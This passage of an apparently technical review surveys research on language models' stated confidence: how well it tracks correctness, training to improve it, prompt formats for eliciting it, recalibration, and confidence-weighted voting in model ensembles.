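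In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know" instead. In four non-reasoning models, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13 for confidence stated in words and 0.20 for confidence stated as a number. The difference for token probabilities was only 0.02. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in their stated confidence.

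If a model commits to an answer whenever its confidence passes some threshold, its confidence will predict that choice well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test whether this explained the result, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. An ensemble that weights answers by stated confidence may therefore give extra influence to models that are merely more ready to commit.

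"Commitment" here means standing behind a finished answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a different kind, the choice between keeping a line of reasoning and revising it. Steering along the direction for that choice moved stated confidence by less than one point on a 0–9 scale, while steering down along a separate confidence direction moved it by more than two points in most cases.

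### Instruction tuning, the chat format and ownership

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a base model to continue text, then using example conversations and human ratings to make it follow instructions, which is called instruction tuning. A chat template marks which parts of the text come from the user and which from the model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effects of instruction tuning and the template by using base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models, and running each tuned version with and without its template.

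The researchers first took confidence from the token probabilities of the four options on MMLU. Average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without the template and 0.22 with it. Most of the increase in error therefore came from the tuning, which also raised accuracy by about four points. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, average ECE was 0.39, 0.55 and 0.61, respectively. These values are high partly because the models had to rate all four options on each question, three of which are wrong.

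The template also matters because it marks whose answer the model is rating. The researchers put the same answer in the model's own turn or in the user's turn, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. The models stated percentages 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. When they used phrases from "very low" to "very high" instead, the difference was 27 points. The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen3 30B's percentages rose by 35 points and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed a rise of 11 points.

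Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. In this test, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, so the model had not chosen most of them, and the label alone was enough to raise its confidence. The same effect may have contributed to Claude Sonnet 4's average of 96% on the HaluEval answers, which Michael and colleagues presented as the model's own.

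Moving an answer into the user's turn requires no extra resources and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated percentages by 0.18 on average. But it mostly corrects how high or low the percentages are overall. Confidence in right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily, so the change does less to help an ensemble choose between them.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

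Training might connect stated confidence to the better internal estimate, but it could also teach something narrower. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten open models to predict their accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. However, the first figure uses the confidence the models stated in words and the second uses a trained probe, so the comparison reflects a change in measurement as well as the effect of training.

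The researchers then compared the trained predictions with two properties of the model's answers. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability *p* that it gives the right option. Its consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favor. With *M* options,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. An accuracy prediction based on consistency would be far too high in this case.

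That is roughly what happened on medical questions. After training on other medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and at 0.81 with its accuracy. It gave high predictions to many questions that it almost always got wrong. On arithmetic, where the training and test topics were similar, its predictions correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic, but went back to tracking consistency on science and medicine. Across all the test questions, the farther a question was from the training data, the closer the prediction was to consistency.

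Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned two things. One is a general ability to detect how concentrated their own answers are, which appeared early in training. The other is how well they do on particular kinds of question, which an outside observer could also learn from their results. Only the second can flag an error that a model makes consistently, and it doesn't extend far beyond familiar questions. These were small models that answered without written reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently.

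In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to train the stated number in Gemma 3 4B, which gave close to the maximum confidence in 98% of its replies. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe on its activations reached 0.837. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% (none right) to 95% (all right). Cacioli then fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer followed by that target.

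Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with targets close to 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. AUROC fell to 0.509, barely above chance, and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back into the training set, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But the model now stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones but was still poorly calibrated. Its accuracy on trivia again fell to about 50%,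 and AUROC on MMLU, which was not in the training data, rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Cacioli treats the result as exploratory because he changed the method after seeing the first result. It also rests on a single training run of one model.

A shortage of low stated confidence also limits reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards such as *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier penalty, so a model earns the highest expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. But the model can learn only from the confidence levels it states during training. Before this training, three reasoning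 models stated less than 50% in fewer than one reply in twenty, even though many of their answers were wrong.

The paper shows why this habit persists. Let *π_i* be the probability that the model states confidence value *i*, *u_i* the average reward for stating it, and *J* the average reward over all values. The push that training gives to the model's internal score *η_i* for that value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

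If a model outputs "30%" in one of every thousand replies, the factor *π_i*, the probability of that output, makes training's push toward 30% a thousand times weaker, no matter how much better that number would be. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 points lower on one set of math problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and set each reply's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the reply's score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. On a question the model gets right 60% of the time, a correct reply gets a target of 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. They then select equal numbers of replies for each target, so that low values are as common as high ones.

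The table compares Qwen3-8B before training, after reinforcement learning with the reward above, and after both stages. Each figure is an average over eight question sets.

| | ECE, math | AUROC, math | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

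In the training run that the paper plots, reinforcement learning alone lowered ECE without raising AUROC, though the averages in the table show a clear gain in discrimination on math. But all the training questions were about math, and on other subjects even the two-stage method raised AUROC by less than 0.06. That fits Yax and colleagues' finding that knowledge of one's own accuracy transfers poorly.

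Xi and colleagues instead replaced the stated confidence in a reasoning model's replies with the probe's reading, then trained a base model from the same family on the edited replies. For Qwen3-14B, ECE on unfamiliar question sets fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Training on the model's measured success rates gave worse calibration, even though those rates were more accurate targets than the probe's readings. Their explanation is that a model can learn to state what its activations already contain, but can only memorize anything else.

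### Errors that a model repeats every time

These results have two possible explanations. The model may have a good estimate of whether it is right but fail to state it. Miao and Ungar take this view, calling the problem "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Alternatively, the model may have only a proxy for being right, such as how firmly it favors one answer, which usually works because the answers it firmly favors are usually correct.

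The two interpretations differ most on errors that a model repeats every time. If the model has a good internal estimate of its accuracy, its activations should indicate doubt about a repeated error even when its stated confidence is 95%. A probe should then detect repeated errors about as well as any others, and training the model to state the probe's estimate should correct its confidence in them. If the model has only a proxy, a firmly held false belief should look the same in its activations as a true one. Probes should then miss many repeated errors, and a model that had learned to state its internal estimate perfectly would still be confident in them.

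Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, ran a test close to the right one. They counted an error as repeated if 15 random samples and the model's single most likely answer were all wrong and all meant the same thing. They measured how well several methods distinguished right answers from repeated errors and, separately, from errors that varied between samples. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

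| Method | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among samples | 0.461 | 0.882 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.633 | 0.819 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | 0.625 | 0.763 |
| Probe fitted on trivia questions | 0.729 | 0.908 |
| Probe fitted on science questions | 0.792 | 0.925 |

Disagreement among samples cannot reveal repeated errors, because on those errors the samples agree by definition. The probes fall between the two predictions. They do much better than chance, so the activations contain some sign of error that is absent from the samples. But in all four models studied, the probes are clearly worse on repeated errors than on varying ones. Some of their success may also come from learning which topics the model gets wrong, as Yax and colleagues describe. The probe fitted on trivia, which could not have learned this for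 science topics, did worse than the one fitted on science.

Other work suggests that activations reflect a proxy for correctness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides false answers into those with no basis in what the model had learned and those that came from a misleading association in its training data. Activations for the second kind largely overlapped with those for true answers. Xi and colleagues' probe was good at telling which questions a model could answer, but when a model gave both right and wrong answers to one question, the probe separated them with an AUROC of only about 0.65. Using it to pick the best answer worked about as well as a majority vote.

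*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that models fail to report information they hold internally. It found that a probe could detect when a model was reasoning from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence worked more like a yes-or-no check on whether the answer looked plausible. This finding may not extend to false beliefs absorbed from training data. A probe may be able to detect a corrupted step because the step conflicts with other things the model has learned, and a false belief may not create any such conflict.

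Both readings are therefore partly right, but about different errors. Stated confidence leaves out information that the activations contain, and training can recover some of it, mainly for questions the model answers inconsistently. When the model repeats the same wrong answer, the activations contain much less of this information. Cacioli's targets could cover such errors only because he used an answer key to count the correct answers among the ten samples. If he had used agreement among the samples instead, every repeated error would have trained the model to state 95% confidence.

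A second model can also help detect repeated errors. Tan and colleagues gave Llama's answers to Qwen2.5-14B and combined a probe on Qwen's activations with the science probe on Llama's. This raised AUROC on Llama's repeated errors from 0.792 to 0.866. The method works because different models often repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases.

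## How should models be asked for their uncertainty before answers are combined?

Most people who build ensembles can't retrain commercial models or read their activations, but they can choose how to word the request for confidence, when to make it, and how to correct the numbers they get. These choices can change a model's stated confidence a great deal even when its answer stays the same.

### Five ways to ask

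| Format | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| One number | "Answer the question, then give the chance that you are right, from 0 to 100." |
| A probability for every option | "Give a probability for each of A, B, C and D. The four must add up to 100." |
| Verbal levels | "Answer the question, then pick one: almost certain, likely, even chance, unlikely, almost no chance." |
| Several guesses | "List your four best guesses, with a probability for each." |
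| Repeated requests | The one-number prompt, sent five times. The system averages the replies. |

Asking for one number is the simplest format, and its main weakness is that the numbers bunch together. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that early chat models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. An example in the prompt can make this worse. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models for a confidence score from 0 to 10 and varied the score in the example reply. Very high example scores pushed the models' own scores toward 8–10. The researchers settled on an example score of 2 for chat models.

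*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of formats. The table gives its results for GPT-4 on science questions (SciQ) and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column measures how well confidence ranks the answers, using the accuracy of those that remain after a system discards the least confident ones, averaged over all cut-offs.

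| Format | ECE, SciQ | ECE, TruthfulQA | Ranking, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.201 | 0.350 | 0.843 |
| Two guesses | 0.140 | 0.315 | 0.813 |
| Four guesses | 0.056 | 0.198 | 0.815 |
| Phrases, with values from a survey of people | 0.148 | 0.241 | 0.835 |
| Phrases, with values from GPT-4's measured accuracy | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.828 |

Asking a model for four guesses instead of one cut the calibration error on SciQ by nearly three quarters. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering how they might be wrong. The extra guesses mainly lowered inflated confidence, and the scores became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The benefit also varied between models. On trivia questions, Claude 1's expected calibration error rose from 0.049 with one guess to 0.075 with four. All of these models date from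 2023, and newer ones may respond differently.

Xiong and colleagues suggest a way to use several guesses while ignoring their stated probabilities. The system asks for a ranked list several times and looks only at the order. If the answers *u* and *v* have probabilities *P(u)* and *P(v)*, the chance that *u* comes before *v* in a list is

$$\frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}$$

The system then finds the probabilities that best fit the lists it received. With only two candidate answers, if *u* comes first in eight lists out of ten, *u* gets 80% and *v* gets 20%. This helps when a model ranks its guesses sensibly but gives them inflated probabilities.

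When a prompt asks for a probability for every option, as Michael and colleagues' did, it has to make clear that only one option can be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option in a separate request, so the four numbers didn't have to add up to 100%. If a model rates the options at 80%, 40%, 20% and 20%, the total is 160%, and rescaling turns the 80% into 50%. No study appears to have compared asking for a probability for every option with asking for a single number on the same questions. For now, the advantage of asking about every option is the extra information about a model's other choices, not a proven gain in calibration.

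Verbal levels work better when the prompt defines them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and prints the range beside each one, so that "Likely" means 0.6 to 0.7. Kumaran uses the same two endpoints and converts each level to the middle of its range. Defining the levels removes most of the ambiguity that Terranova and colleagues found in free hedging phrases. But having only a few levels discards information. Zhang and colleagues compared three levels with a score from 0 to 10 on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and the numeric scores varied far more. They also did better as voting weights, but the test was small and changed both the wording and the weights.

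### Averaging repeated requests

One way to repeat the request is to keep the answer fixed and ask for its rating several times, as Elahi and colleagues do with three requests. Averaging the ratings reduces random variation, which differs greatly between tasks. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) found that Claude's repeated ratings of the same question had an average standard deviation of 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.127 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the variation is independent between requests, averaging five ratings reduces the GPQA figure to about 0.057. Averaging does not reduce overconfidence that all five ratings share.

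If the provider releases token probabilities, a single request can do much of the same work. Wang and colleagues have the model begin its confidence with "0." and read the probability of each possible next digit *d*. The confidence is then

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

If the model is evenly split between 9 and 6, this gives (0.95 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.80, whereas the generated text would show only one digit.

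The other way is to have the model answer the whole question again each time. The system then has to combine different answers as well as different ratings. Suppose three of five replies choose B, each at 70% confidence, and the other two choose C, at 40% and 30%. Agreement alone puts B at 60%. Xiong and colleagues divide the confidence stated for B by the total for all replies, which gives 210 / 280, or 75%. Wang and colleagues average the confidence stated in the replies that chose B, which gives 70%.

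Xiong and colleagues' formula has a practical flaw. If all five replies give B at 40%, the formula returns 200 / 200, or 100%, although the stated confidence was low every time. Wang and colleagues' average would return 40%.

### Small changes in wording

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) kept each answer fixed and asked the model for its confidence again in different words. One version asked how likely the answer was to be wrong. For DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. The wording alone moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold.

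*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that rewording the request for confidence changes a model's stated confidence more than rewording the request for an answer does. On the paper's stability measure, stated confidence scored 0.913 when the confidence request was reworded and 0.986 when the answer request was reworded.

Irrelevant text in the prompt can also change stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues preceded the question with short remarks that praised the model, criticized it or had nothing to do with the task. All three kinds raised average stated confidence from 8.4 out of 10 to between 8.6 and 8.8, and weakened its correlation with the model's token probabilities. Telling the model to report those probabilities made no significant difference. An ensemble should therefore use one fixed wording, and its designer should not assume that scores collected with different wordings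 are comparable.

### Before or after the answer

A system can prompt a model for its confidence before it answers ("Don't solve this. How likely are you to get it right?") or afterwards ("Here is your answer. How likely is it to be right?"). *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two on 1,800 questions in each of three domains.

| Model | Domain | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
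|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| | Math | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | Math | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Average of five open models | Facts | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| | Logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| | Math | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

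Asking later usually gave better results, though most of the improvements were small. Across the seven models and three domains, AUROC rose in 20 of 21 cases and ECE fell in 19. Most of these differences are about as large as the variation between runs, but their direction is very consistent.

Kale reports the largest improvement in mathematics and suggests that working through a problem reveals information that the question alone does not contain. That result depends mainly on Claude, whose AUROC rose from chance level to 0.79. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.03 in mathematics, and the open models' AUROC improved least in that subject. The two prompts differed in content as well as timing, since only the first included an instruction to consider the number of steps and what might go wrong.

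Asking a model for its confidence after it answers takes more than twice as much computation as asking before, because the model has to produce the answer first. An ensemble that votes needs the answers anyway, so asking afterward adds only a few tokens.

### Two different questions

A model that states 60% before answering and 90% afterwards may be right both times. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, explain why. Let *x* be the question, *z* the model's reasoning and *ŷ* its answer. The two estimates are

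$$p_{\text{before}} = P(\text{right}\mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(\text{right}\mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

Before answering, a model can estimate the chance that it will solve the problem. After answering, it can estimate the chance that this particular answer is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. The best possible estimate before each attempt is 60%. The best possible estimates afterwards are 100% for the six right answers and 0% for the four wrong ones, which also average 60%.

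CALIBER is a training method that makes a model estimate its chance of being right twice, once before it reasons and again after it answers. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times. The reward for the first estimate depends on its squared distance from the share of attempts that succeeded. The reward for the second depends on its squared distance from 1 if that attempt was right and from 0 if it was wrong.

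Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on math problems. On new problems, the smaller model's second estimate had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that trained only one estimate. The larger model's second estimate had an ECE of 0.022, compared with 0.023 for a method that asked for an estimate only before the answer. But that method's AUROC was 0.508, compared with 0.797 for CALIBER, so its estimates were nearly useless for identifying errors even though they were right on average.

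The researchers then swapped the two targets. On math, this quadrupled the larger model's ECE but slightly lowered the smaller model's. On three unfamiliar question sets, both models had a lower ECE with the matched targets. On trivia, for example, the larger model's ECE was 0.111 with matched targets and 0.256 with swapped ones.

A vote chooses between particular answers, so it needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct. An estimate of how likely the model is to answer the question correctly is less useful. If a system samples one model ten times, a perfect estimate of this kind is the same for all ten replies, so weighting by it gives the same result as a majority vote. Between different models, it does show which model tends to do better on such a question, but it gives a model's poor attempt the same weight as a good one.

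The first estimate is more useful for deciding which models to run. *Blind Spots* (2026), which tests models on command-line tasks, asks each model for its chance of success from the instructions alone and averages five replies. A system could use such an estimate to send a task to a stronger model before a weaker one tries and fails.

Even the second estimate may not change much in response to the answer. On the unfamiliar question sets, the smaller CALIBER model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when its answer was wrong.

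### In the same reply or a second request

A system can ask a model to state its confidence in the same reply as its answer or in a second request. Xiong and colleagues proposed asking in a separate conversation because people often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. Consistent with this reasoning, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer lower when it appears in the user's turn.

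Direct comparisons give mixed results on whether to ask for confidence in a second request. In Tian and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, a second request raised ECE from 0.234 to 0.340 on science questions and from 0.068 to 0.131 on trivia. Meyer and colleagues found that a second request made DeepSeek Flash underconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 78% on answers that were right 91% of the time, and its AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.920. Claude Sonnet 5's AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.959, but its ECE got worse. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so the AUROC differences could easily be due to chance.

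Asking for confidence in a second request has the advantage that it can't affect an answer the model has already given. Miao and Ungar steered the stated confidence of models that solved and rated a problem in one reply, and the more they changed the confidence, the less accurate the answers became. When they steered a separate rating request, the answers were unaffected.

### Asking, token probabilities and repeated sampling

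In 2023, asking commercial chat models to state their confidence looked like the best choice. Tian and colleagues reported that stated confidence often had about half the calibration error of the models' own probabilities. Most of those models did not release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers. Their comparison is therefore between stated confidence and agreement among samples. Stated confidence was clearly better on calibration but not on ranking. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ranking score was 0.937 when it was asked for one number and 0.950 with sampling.

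Xiong and colleagues found that methods using token probabilities did better than asking models for their confidence, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 in the example they highlight. Neither figure is far above chance. Measuring agreement among sampled answers improved error detection, but no method was best everywhere.

The October 2025 comparison by Hobelsberger and colleagues favored token probabilities. They tested a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, and included a combined method that multiplies the uncertainty in an answer's token probabilities by how much the answer differs from ten other samples. The table gives AUROC scores. They reported results for agreement alone on only two of the four question sets.

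| Question set | Asking once | Token probabilities | Agreement among samples | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.646 | 0.673 | – | 0.687 |
| SQuAD (reading a passage) | 0.573 | 0.836 | 0.758 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.700 | 0.841 | 0.793 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 0.548 | 0.838 | – | 0.786 |

Asking the model for its confidence only once performed worst on every question set. On the math problems, the model stated an average confidence of 99% but was right 65% of the time. Asking five times and combining the replies with Xiong and colleagues' formula raised AUROC to 0.736 on the math problems and 0.746 on the reading questions, but did not help on the other two sets.

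Newer and larger models can give the opposite result. In Meyer and colleagues' test on 99 trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, while agreement with three further samples had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. Part of the gap comes from using only three samples, which allow just four different scores and so produce many ties. But all three samples also repeated four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. Averaging stated confidence with agreement brought no reliable improvement. Han and colleagues' radiology results also suggest that the best method depends on the model, since agreement was much better than stated confidence for Gemini-3-Pro and slightly worse for Claude.

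Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how researchers read token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts, using five open models and four question sets. After the bare question, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. After the prompt that had produced the answer, their average AUROC rose to 0.757. Most of the increase came from the instructions in the prompt, such as a request for a short guess. With a prompt that asked for a short answer without mentioning confidence, the two methods were nearly equal.

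A designer with access to token probabilities should use those computed under the prompt that generated the answer. For small open models, these are the strongest single signal of uncertainty, and they take almost no extra compute. For commercial models that do not release them, asking the model to state its confidence is a reasonable default, and repeated sampling is worth the extra queries mainly where a test on similar questions shows a gain.

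### Does the request change the answer?

If asking for confidence made a model less accurate, an ensemble could lose more than it gained. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues ran 30 open models on eight classification tasks with and without the request. On an accuracy scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect, chat models scored 0.367 with the request and 0.370 without it, a difference well within chance. Base models scored 0.405 without the request and either 0.405 or 0.413 with it, depending on the prompt.

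The request slightly lowered the base models' average token probability for the chosen option, from 0.617 to 0.569 or 0.596. Chat models showed no significant change.

These are averages, which can stay the same even when individual answers change. If the request turned 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same, but the ensemble would receive different votes. No published study seems to have counted such changes question by question, and Zhang and colleagues' test didn't include the large reasoning models that many ensembles now use. A designer can avoid the problem by collecting the answer first and asking about it in a second request, but the calibration results for this method are mixed, as described above.

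### Recalibration

A designer can recalibrate the numbers from any format afterwards, using questions with known answers. The simplest way is a lookup table, like the one that changed Always-90's 90s to 70s. Tian and colleagues built one for phrases, which is why the last row of their results has such a low ECE.

A table needs many questions for each level, so most systems fit a formula to all the levels at once. Elahi and colleagues use beta scaling, which turns a stated probability *p* into

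$$\tilde{p} = \sigma\bigl(a\ln p - b\ln(1-p) + c\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The parameters *a*, *b* and *c* are the ones that give the highest probability to the results observed on the labelled questions. Two older methods are special cases. Platt scaling sets *a* equal to *b*, so it multiplies the log-odds of *p* by one number and adds another. Temperature scaling also sets *c* to zero, so it only divides the log-odds by a single number *T*, the temperature. (This is separate from the temperature setting that controls randomness in generated text.)

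Suppose model A answers 200 labelled questions. It states 90% confidence on 100 of them and gets 70 right, and it states 60% confidence on the other 100 and gets 40 right.

| Stated confidence | Observed accuracy | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 68% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 53% | 40% |

The best temperature is about 3. Dividing the log-odds of 90%, ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, by 3 gives 0.73, the log-odds of 68%. Temperature scaling can't lower the 60% to 40%, because dividing log-odds by a positive number keeps any confidence above 50% above 50%. Platt scaling can match both levels because it has a second parameter. It multiplies the log-odds by 0.70 and subtracts 0.69, which turns 2.20 into 0.85, the log-odds of 70%. Beta scaling's third parameter lets it correct high and low confidence by different amounts, which matters only when a model uses more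 than two levels.

Correcting a model's stated confidence can greatly reduce its calibration error. Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature on a fifth of their questions and tested it on the rest. When GPT-4 gave its confidence as a single number, the correction lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.201 to 0.084 on science questions and from 0.350 to 0.156 on TruthfulQA. On trivia, where GPT-4 was already well calibrated, ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.038.

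Each model in an ensemble needs its own correction. Suppose model A's answers at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, while model B's answers at 60% are right 80% of the time. If A gives one answer at 90% and B gives another at 60%, an ensemble using the raw numbers would choose A's answer. Correcting each model separately changes these to 70% for A and 80% for B, so the ensemble would choose B's. A shared formula that raises or lowers both numbers together would still rank A's answer first.

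The labelled questions also have to resemble the ones the ensemble will answer. Claude Sonnet 4 was well calibrated on one of Michael and colleagues' question sets and badly overconfident on another, so a correction fitted on the first would have done little for the second. The correction has to be refitted when the model version or the wording of the request changes. The number of questions matters too, because an accuracy of 70% measured on 100 questions has a 95% interval from about 61% to 79%.

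Errors in the answer key distort the correction too. When Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that their automatic scoring had marked wrong, they found four right answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5. After they corrected these marks and dropped one disputed question, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 5. A correction fitted to the original marks would have made both models underconfident.

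Recalibration can't separate two answers that have the same stated confidence, no matter how much labelled data is available. All three formulas are monotone, meaning they never reverse the order of two confidence levels, so a model's ranking of its own answers and its AUROC stay the same. A lookup table can reorder levels when a higher one proves less accurate.

If a model gives every answer the same rating, as Always-90 did, its ratings will still be identical after correction. The ensemble can use the corrected rating only to weight that model relative to the others.

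## How can stated confidence change the result of a vote?

Once an ensemble has an answer and a stated confidence from each model, it needs a rule for choosing the final answer. Most rules give each vote a weight *w_i*, add up the weights behind each answer *k*, and choose the answer with the highest total:

$$\text{score}(k) = \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} w_i$$

Here *y_i* is model *i*'s answer. The rules differ only in the weight they give each answer, which can depend on the model's stated confidence *c_i* or on *acc_i*, its accuracy on questions with known answers.

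| Rule | Weight of model *i*'s vote |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 |
| Sum of confidences | *c_i* |
| Sum of log-odds | ln(*c_i* / (1 − *c_i*)) |
| Known accuracy | ln(acc_i / (1 − acc_i)) |

A fifth rule, highest confidence wins, takes the answer of the model that states the highest confidence, without adding anything up. With two models, all three rules that use stated confidence give the more confident model's answer, so they can differ only when there are three or more models.

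Suppose one model answers A with 95% confidence and two models answer B with 70% confidence each.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 2 | B |
| Highest confidence wins | 0.95 | 0.70 | A |
| Sum of confidences | 0.95 | 1.40 | B |
| Sum of log-odds | 2.94 | 1.69 | A |

The last two rules give different weights to the same stated confidences. Summing confidences makes a 95% vote count 1.4 times as much as a 70% vote, and summing log-odds makes it count 3.5 times as much.

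### The case for one vote each

The mathematical argument for majority voting is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. It concerns voters who choose between two options, one of which is right. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent. For an odd number of voters *n*, the majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{n-h}$$

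Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five and 92% with eleven. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and larger groups do worse.

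Voters are independent if learning that one is right does not change the chance that another is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why voting separately does not guarantee independence. A witness who lies convincingly can mislead every juror, even if the jurors never speak to each other. Language models that learned from much of the same text can share errors in the same way.

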